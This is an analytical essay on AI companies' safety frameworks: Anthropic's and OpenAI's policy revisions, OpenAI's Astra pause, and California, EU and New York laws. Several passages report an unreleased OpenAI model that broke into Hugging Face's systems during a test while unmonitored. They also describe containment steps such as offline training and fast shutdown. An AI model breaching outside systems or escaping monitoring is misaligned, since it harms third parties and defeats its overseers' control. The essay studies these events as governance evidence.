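A shared pressure explains these similarities at least as well. All three companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and each would fall behind if it paused alone. Google had already observed that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless other developers adopt them. Under this pressure, each company could have written a competitor clause independently, especially since METR had supplied the idea. The companies might also be adding to the pressure, since each one's clause gives its rivals another reason to doubt that anyone will pause.

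Anthropic believes that companies follow one another. It had hoped to start a "race to the top", and it says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. If that is right, a retreat by Anthropic could spread in the same way. GovAI worried that other companies would use version 3.0 of the policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

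The revisions that followed version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework don't clearly show that it influenced other developers. Meta and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks within two months, and theirs were the only two revisions that strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened. Work on both had probably begun before version 3.0, so they may be weak evidence about Anthropic's influence. xAI's revision in June and Naver's in July mostly loosened existing commitments. But xAI had also weakened more commitments than it strengthened in August 2025, before version 3.0, and Naver has no earlier revision to compare.

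OpenAI may be a better test, since it decided in August 2026 to rewrite its framework. If the new version separated company plans from industry recommendations, and promised delay only under conditions like those in Anthropic's appendix, that would be much stronger evidence of imitation than another general reference to competitors.

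## Whether frameworks change what developers do

Revisions show what companies are willing to promise. The effect of those promises depends on whether a company keeps them when doing so would hurt its business, and on what it would have done without a framework. The second is hard to establish because developers have other reasons to be careful, including customers' expectations, the risk of lawsuits and the beliefs of their own staff. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

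### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and matched each one to a level of model ability. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. ASL-3 applied to models that reached its threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

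On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. It hadn't established that the model was over the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but its policy called for the stronger safeguards unless tests could rule that out, and this time they couldn't. Anthropic added classifiers, smaller models that read requests and answers and block those about such weapons. It also tightened its protection of the model's weights.

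Classifiers add to the cost of each use of the model. In tests Anthropic reported in early 2025, an earlier version of them raised running costs by about 24 per cent. Classifiers can also block harmless questions from biologists. Anthropic still released Opus 4, so the policy affected how it released the model but not whether it did.

According to AI News, Anthropic claims three results for the policy, including faster development and activation of ASL-3 safeguards. The faster work on safeguards is plausible, because a rule tied to a model's ability gives engineers a reason to build a classifier before anyone needs it. But Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, and a company whose founders worried about these dangers would probably have built some protection anyway.

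Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models could help someone develop biological weapons. Since all three companies had frameworks, comparing them doesn't show whether the frameworks or a shared worry led to the stronger safeguards. A developer with an equally capable model and no framework would make a better comparison.

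Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet before complying with it. Eight days before the release, it amended its ASL-3 security rules so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might use their access to steal the weights. It may have had good reasons, since insiders are very hard to stop. The episode suggests that staff took the text seriously enough to change it when they couldn't or wouldn't meet it, so the text had some influence, though less than the original promise implied.

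### OpenAI's pause over Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "Critical" cyber capabilities, its highest threshold. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

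OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. This counts as the halt that its framework calls for at "Critical" only if the safeguards on the remaining work were adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself. But it acted when the model might have reached the threshold, without waiting to be sure.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework required the slowdown. But OpenAI also had a second reason, because one of its unreleased models had shortly before broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, let readers separate most of OpenAI's steps by cause.

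| What OpenAI did | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped running its best models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | The breach | Lifted case by case |
| Paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The breach, according to the September post; the August post also mentions Astra | Two weeks |
| Paused Astra work that didn't meet the stricter security rules | The finding about Astra | Much of it still paused on 18 August |
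| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | The finding about Astra | Started on 7 August |
| Held back its largest planned training run | Both | Until 28 August |

The steps that followed the finding about Astra are the best evidence that the framework mattered. The other steps followed a breach that would have alarmed even a company with no framework. OpenAI had also begun to slow down before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios reports that earlier the same week, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

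The breach also exposed a gap in the rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, so if OpenAI had rated this model lower, it could have followed the framework exactly and still suffered the breach, which would be means–ends decoupling.

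OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives a figure only for monitoring, which takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the model use being monitored (inference). Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is too high, because monitoring adds 20 units of computing to every 100 used to run the model, or a sixth of the new total. If monitored inference makes up only half the computing in a training run, monitoring increases the run's total computing by about 10 per cent.

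The delay was fairly short, with OpenAI restarting its largest run three weeks after the first announcement. Four days later it declared that Astra did meet the "Critical" threshold, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. This is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, which are only one layer of protection. The framework gives no figure that an outsider could use to judge whether this was enough.

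OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. A bank might hesitate to buy protection from a company whose models were helping the attackers. Meanwhile, the US government was working out how to evaluate models before release, and OpenAI told officials about the delay.

Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks in April 2026, so its behaviour gives a rough idea of what a company does without such a rule. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and an executive called the release "deliberately more conservative". So a developer may limit a model's release even if no threshold requires it to. The distinctive effect of OpenAI's framework was probably on the company's internal work, which customers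 can't see and commercial pressure is less likely to affect.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" its framework. Constantin describes this as a rewrite and reports that the company thought the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted its systems. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. In November, however, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, automatically stops the work if its monitoring detects that a model has got online, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

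OpenAI therefore changed its practice before it changed its framework. Ceremonial adoption would have produced a new document first and little change in practice. But until OpenAI publishes the new version, it can relax these practices without amending a public commitment.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic's next test concerned its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows what the company told investors before it sold shares to the public. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but that it was uncertain about this. A day later, in a second amendment, the company said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall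 rate of progress.

Zinner points out that these statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the research. Acting on expected progress is also more cautious than waiting for a model that has clearly crossed the threshold. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported on the eve of the share sale that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

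The activation probably required less of Anthropic than the old policy would have. None of the steps the company planned to take on its own under version 3.0 necessarily delays a model. Anthropic had also changed the threshold earlier in the year (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026), so outsiders can't simply compare November's announcement with April's definition.

It is also unclear how much of the disclosure was due to the policy. A company selling shares in the United States has to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic might have had to say something similar anyway. The policy at least gave it a defined threshold to report on. The announcement also did not obviously hurt Anthropic, which warned investors of a danger but also told them that its research was accelerating. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, alleges that the company privately presents self-improving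 AI to investors as its competitive advantage.

Anthropic took a more expensive step on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards a law he would like to see. If they were voluntary, the framework didn't compel them.

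In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Nine months later, the company held back its releases without waiting for its competitors. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a framework's text predicts what a developer will do. The leaders' view of the danger seems to have mattered more than the text, so the company's restraint is reassuring only as long as they hold that view.

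The pause may also do little to reduce the danger that the November threshold describes. If that danger is AI speeding up AI research, most of the risk arises inside the company, where staff could keep using a model that the public can't buy.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The company recovers some of that loss through recruiting, since by Amodei's account many recruits joined because of its responsible practices. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practices.

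### Where conduct fell short

The broadest evidence that companies don't always keep their promises comes from an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They covered subjects such as testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

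The scores depend on disclosure, which favors companies that publish a lot. The White House commitments also had no capability thresholds, so they didn't specify when a company should stop. The scores are better evidence of how companies treat voluntary promises in general than of how they treat safety frameworks.

Disputes over the frameworks are often about what the text means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required protections against the model itself acting harmfully, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. It argued that this also broke California's law. OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only when strong cyber skills came with an ability to work alone for long periods, and it called its own wording ambiguous. An outsider can't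 settle such a dispute by reading the documents, because the company wrote the rule, interprets it and holds most of the evidence about the model.

People also dispute whether changing a rule counts as breaking it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's February revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A member of Anthropic's staff, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

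Both can be right. Anthropic had kept something like a legal way out, but the same writer concedes that it was easy to think it had made a binding promise. People who joined or supported the company because of that impression got less than they expected. Thezvi still thinks the new version of the framework will have some influence on what Anthropic does.

### Which cases become public

These examples leave out decisions that a company did not want to publicise and that nobody else could discover. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to announce the ASL-3 safeguards and the finding about Astra. The Hugging Face breach would have been hard to conceal because it had a victim outside the company. Anthropic reported its November threshold in a document for investors.

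If the public learns of a larger share of compliance than of failures, developers can seem to follow their frameworks much more often than they do. Suppose developers face twenty decisions in which their frameworks call for something expensive, and they comply in ten. If they announce nine of those ten, and outsiders discover two of the ten failures, the public will know of eleven cases. Developers will seem to have complied in nine of the eleven, or 82 per cent, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

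Public evidence can also understate how well frameworks work. A company that shelves a model after a worrying test may say nothing, because an announcement would tell rivals about its research. The decision would be strong evidence that frameworks work, but nobody outside the company would hear of it. Some failures are even harder to detect, because if a company never runs a test that its framework calls for, there is no result for anyone to ignore or leak.

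### What evidence would settle the matter

Records of delayed releases would help most. Before the dangerous-capability tests began, a company could give an auditor its planned release date and security budget for each model, then later report the actual date and spending. If models that crossed a threshold slipped by two months on average and the others came out on time, the tests would seem to affect releases. But the most capable models might be late for other reasons, so the best comparison would be between models just above a threshold and models just below it.

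Even this would show only that a company responds to its tests. To learn whether it would have responded without a framework, an auditor would need to know what staff proposed before anyone raised the policy, and who changed their mind because of it. That information is in emails, minutes and the memories of people who attended the meetings.

Some outsiders may now get enough access to check whether frameworks change what developers do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover on-site work, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Amodei says that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators and wants them to have access like an employee's. The evaluators' reports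 will be much more useful if they can publish findings that the companies dislike.

Goals with deadlines are an easier way to check whether a framework changes what a developer does. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people who report such flaws. The company had only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September.

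Outsiders can check a date more easily than a judgement about acceptable risk. But Anthropic chose the goal and assessed its own success, and it might well have wanted such a system without a framework. Missed goals would be more informative, especially if finishing them would have meant delaying a product. Anthropic archives the original wording of goals it has completed or substantially changed, so outsiders will be able to see whether it finishes the goals that would delay a product or rewrites them.

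## What changes when the law requires a framework

A developer that sets its own safety goals and judges whether it has met them answers mostly to critics. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks. The European Union and New York have adopted similar rules, so companies now have legal duties tied to a kind of document they first wrote voluntarily. The threat of a fine might make developers keep their commitments, but it also gives them a reason to commit to less.

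### How California made frameworks compulsory

California's lawmakers first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 1047, based a new bill, SB 53, on that advice.

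A draft of the law would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, but the final law does not require them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

The final text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The company chooses its approach, so it could set a very high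 threshold and still comply.

The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must normally send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, and it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

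A company must review its framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it has thirty days to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the term.

### Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them one way to show that they comply. A company can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but must then satisfy the Act by other means.

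Signatories must keep a safety framework and assess it at least once a year. According to Zhu, they must also explain how and why they changed it, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The Code is stricter than SB 53 about what a framework must contain. In a passage METR quotes, signatories agree to define "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

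New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought the law closer to California's.

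| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in revenue, with a model above 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue, with definitions close to California's | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
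| Who enforces them | Attorney General | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The figure for New York's penalty comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An earlier summary, Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, gives $3 million for repeat offences and says that previous versions of the bill set fines of $10 million and $30 million.

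California's maximum fine for a single violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company required to have a framework, though a court might find several violations. In Europe, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

### Borrowing in both directions

California's legislators openly took the idea of safety frameworks from the companies. SB 53's opening section describes frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily.

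SB 53 also resembles the companies' frameworks in some of its details. OpenAI's biological threshold discounts help already available in 2021, and SB 53 similarly excludes information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model. The law also quantifies the "severe" harm that the companies describe, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

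California's SB 53 has clear counterparts to five of the nine elements that METR found in companies' frameworks: thresholds, safeguards on released models, security for model weights, accountability and plans for updates. It also partly covers the timing of tests. But it leaves companies to decide whether to draw out a model's full ability in tests and whether to set conditions for halting deployment or development. Companies have a reason to leave halting conditions out of the framework the law requires, because they must obey any they include.

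The companies have since borrowed from the law. In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a phrase from the EU Code. The Code calls for measurable levels of risk, but xAI's new rule is harder for an outsider to measure than the old one. When Microsoft cut its framework discussions from two a year to one, the minimum in both California and Europe, it said it was aligning with its regulatory obligations. In this case, a legal minimum seems to have lowered a voluntary standard.

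So far, SB 53 hasn't led any new developer to publish a framework. In September 2026, nine months after the law took effect, Zhu found the same twelve developers with published frameworks. Most of the American companies large enough to need a framework already had one, so few were left to add. The EU Code may have had effects that don't appear in this count, since signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office and needn't publish them in full. Mistral signed the Code, for example, so it may have written a framework that the public hasn't seen.

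Other states have copied California much faster than developers copied one another. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Illinois has passed a similar law. Hochul said she followed California to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. She signed her bill thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, so New York had no results to judge it by. A single standard is a good reason to copy a law, but it doesn't show that the law works. New York adapted the model by giving its new office the power to write detailed rules, which might eventually let it demand more than a description.

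### The breach that SB 53 didn't cover

The first serious incident after SB 53 took effect was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the breach didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a critical incident helps explain why. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

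California sued OpenAI anyway in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. No court has yet tested these claims. The laws cited on the complaint's first page concern unfair competition and public nuisance, and would have applied to OpenAI even if SB 53 had never passed.

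Developers could therefore already get into legal trouble by describing their safeguards inaccurately. SB 53 adds a duty to have a framework and follow it, which should matter most for companies that would otherwise say very little. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Why some companies now keep two documents

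Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework as well as its Preparedness Framework. The split makes sense because a company that risks a fine for missing a goal will set goals it is sure to reach, and a separate voluntary policy lets it aim higher. But the company may then be bound only by the modest goals in the framework the law requires.

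One of Anthropic's commitments shows how this can happen. In version 2.2 of its voluntary policy, Anthropic said it expected a "sampling-based audit" of whether its security controls worked, and regular testing by renowned outside experts. It dropped this passage from version 3.0, and Zhu traced what remained to the compliance document, where Anthropic writes that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The promise gained legal force but lost most of its detail, and Anthropic didn't mention the move in its account of the revision. A regulator can at least ask for proof of the independent review, though a sceptic will say the company kept the part that was easy to satisfy.

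In the compliance document, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with reasons within thirty days of any material update. This promise follows SB 53 closely and goes slightly beyond it. The changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so nobody can check the changelog against them. SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep old versions public.

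A second document may not limit a company's legal duties. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls it. A prosecutor could argue that Anthropic's voluntary policy fits this definition too. Anthropic could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has named which document that is. Even if Anthropic won that argument, the ban on misleading statements would still cover what it says about risk in the voluntary policy. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI broke California law with GPT-5.3-Codex could depend partly on which of OpenAI's documents counts as its framework.

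### When organisations shape the law they obey

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies influence the meaning of the laws that regulate them. In the 1960s, American law banned discrimination at work without making clear what employers had to do. In a 1992 article, Edelman argued that employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as anti-discrimination policies and special offices, which left managers free to run the workplace largely as before.

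In a 1999 study, Edelman and two colleagues then examined internal grievance procedures. Personnel specialists had recommended these to employers as protection against lawsuits, although courts gave that idea little support at the time. Employers adopted them, and judges later began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment. A further study of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control.

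Judges took decades to accept employers' procedures, but safety frameworks entered the law much earlier, when California wrote what AI companies had invented into SB 53. The statute also requires companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which lets the industry keep influencing what compliance means.

SB 53 may be easier to satisfy with documents alone than civil rights law was. A worker who suffered discrimination could sue even if the employer had excellent policies, because discrimination itself was illegal. SB 53 sets no safety standard separate from the companies' own frameworks, and only the Attorney General can seek its penalties. But it explicitly requires companies to follow their frameworks, so the Attorney General doesn't have to accept a framework as proof that the company follows it.

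Edelman also emphasised the professionals who interpret a law for their employers, and in AI policy this is a small group. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of how California should implement SB 53, lists where its contributors now work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group, has joined Anthropic. An adviser to the study has joined OpenAI, and another contributor works for the California office that receives incident reports. Regulators and developers are therefore likely to have similar ideas about what a good framework looks like. These moves don't show that anyone gave biased advice, and the state needs people who understand the subject.

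### Revisions before and after January 2026

Companies did not become more open about their revisions once SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By Zhu's strict standard, they failed to announce 60 per cent of material changes before then (92 of 153) and 67 per cent afterwards (160 of 239).

These figures come from only three revisions before that date and five after it, mostly by different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods, and the combined share of changes they failed to announce barely changed, from 61 per cent before to 63 per cent after.

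The result is also weak evidence about whether companies are obeying the law, because SB 53 requires a justification and Zhu measured whether companies identified each change. Anthropic explained its February revision at great length, which could satisfy the law without any mention of dozens of smaller changes. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would be an easy way to provide one.

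xAI is a more direct test, and these percentages leave it out because it published no account of its revisions. Zhu counted 44 material changes in its June 2026 version, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. If SB 53 covers xAI and these changes amount to a "material modification", xAI should have published a justification by the end of July. Unless Zhu missed one, this looks like a clear case for the Attorney General to examine.

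### Better practice or better paperwork

The strongest evidence that SB 53 could change practice is its protections for employees. Staff responsible for the most serious risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. A manager who wants to skip a test now has to consider that the person running it is legally protected and can reach the board. These rules affect what Alexander calls an institution's power structures and relationships, which a company can't copy from a rival's document.

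Research on discrimination law gives some reason for hope. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that employers made the broadest gains in managerial diversity when they made particular people responsible for it, and that diversity training did much less. If safety works the same way, a law should do more good by strengthening the people who run safety tests than by requiring a longer description of the tests.

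The law also makes some broken promises easier to punish. A large developer that released a model without its promised test results, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now break the law, and anyone could see that the results were missing.

Much of the remaining information is not public. The reports on incidents and internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. There may be good security reasons for this, but outsiders have to rely on officials to notice when a company's private reports don't match its published framework. *Trust but Verify* is mainly a guide to carrying out the law and doesn't measure whether companies comply. It does recommend building up the organisations that can test companies' claims and making sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, which suggests that both are lacking.

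The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but a weaker reason to let them choose how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears much of that risk. SB 53 is better suited to making companies follow their own rules than to making sure those rules prevent harm.

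State laws may not last long enough for anyone to judge them. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports. If Congress passed it, companies could drop whatever the federal rules didn't require. If some still protected employees who report problems and published test results they would rather not share, it would show that these practices no longer depended on the law.

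## How unwritten safety norms spread and weaken

AI developers published safety tests alongside their models for several years before any law required it. Some also let outsiders test models before release or published statements of how a model should behave. These practices began as unwritten norms, and companies have since written parts of them into pledges. They don't spread in quite the same way as safety frameworks.

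### What makes a norm more than a habit

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes norms from habits in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book on social norms. Most people brush their teeth every morning out of habit and would carry on even if everyone else stopped. But people follow a social norm only under certain conditions.

Bicchieri defines a rule as a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it, and they must believe that enough others expect them to follow it. Some people also need to believe that others might punish them for breaking it, even if only with gossip or open criticism.

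These conditions matter because following a norm often has drawbacks. A developer that publishes a worrying test result may help its rivals or someone who wants to sue it. It might accept that risk if its rivals publish too, but not if it were the only one. A company that publishes because its customers insist isn't following a norm in this sense, since it would continue even if every rival stopped.

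A norm can also exist while people avoid situations where it applies. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who never broke the norm of returning favours but mended their roofs at night so that neighbours couldn't offer help and be owed something in return.

Bicchieri and Xiao (2008) ran an experiment in which one person decides how to divide money with another. When what people expected others to do conflicted with what they thought others approved of, their choices followed what they expected others to do. If companies behave similarly, one that stops publishing its tests could weaken the norm even while everyone still agrees that publishing is right.

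### Why one company can make or break a norm

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed how much a group's behavior can depend on one member. His model gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. An information cascade spreads because people learn from one another's choices, but in Granovetter's model they may learn nothing and still join in, because acting becomes easier or more rewarding as more people do it.

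Suppose five developers are deciding whether to publish a safety report with each new model. Company A will publish regardless of what the others do. B will publish once one other company has, C once two have, D once three have, and E once four have. A publishes, which is enough for B, and the two of them are enough for C. D then follows, and then E, so all five publish.

Now suppose that B needs two earlier publishers instead of one. A publishes, but B and C are each waiting for a second company, so nobody follows. The two industries differ only in that one company is slightly more hesitant, yet five companies publish in the first and only one in the second. An observer might conclude that the second industry cares much less about safety, which is the kind of inference Granovetter warned against.

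In each round, the companies that publish are those whose thresholds are no higher than the number publishing in the round before. The number publishing goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the first industry and 0, 1, 1 in the second, where the process stops.

Granovetter's simple version doesn't allow anyone to drop out, but a small extension shows how a norm can collapse. Suppose all five companies publish, and each continues only while the number of others publishing meets its original threshold. The lower the threshold of the company that stops, the more companies stop after it. If E stops for good, the other four carry on. If B stops, E stops too because only three others still publish, then D stops, then C, until only A is left. If A stops, all the others do too.

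The extension also shows why some norms recover and others don't. Suppose C stops publishing until the others have reacted, then reconsiders. With the original thresholds, A and B are still publishing, so C resumes, followed by D and E. If B's threshold is two, B has also stopped by then, leaving only A, and nobody returns. In both industries, all five companies would have kept publishing indefinitely if C had never stopped, so the norm can look equally secure in both until a company stops publishing.

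Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in people's behaviour can make such cascades less fragile. In the stalled industry, B might have a 10 per cent chance of publishing anyway at each release. Its chance of publishing at least once in ten releases would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If B publishes and nobody then drops out, C, D and E will follow.

Nobody can observe a real company's threshold, and companies surely care more about some rivals than others. The model shows that a norm could collapse quickly, but anyone who assigns the thresholds afterwards can make the model fit any outcome.

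### System cards

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. The system card grew out of the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019 to record a model's intended use, known limitations and performance across groups of people, according to *Knowledge Cards* (2026). Promptfoo's *System Cards Go Hard* tentatively traces the first system card to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI published another for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed.

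Developers soon put part of the norm in writing. In July 2023 several companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on their most powerful new models, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments made a similar promise the next year. But neither pledge specified how long a card should be or whether it had to appear on the day of the model's release.

Between late March and July 2025, four developers published less documentation for new models than critics expected. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card and published a six-page one three weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Fortune, called this documentation "meager". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, and xAI released Grok 4 without one in July.

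OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI disputed whether the norm applied to GPT-4.1 without rejecting the norm itself. The argument was reasonable if the stronger models' tests covered the same dangers, but it left OpenAI to decide which of its models counted as frontier models.

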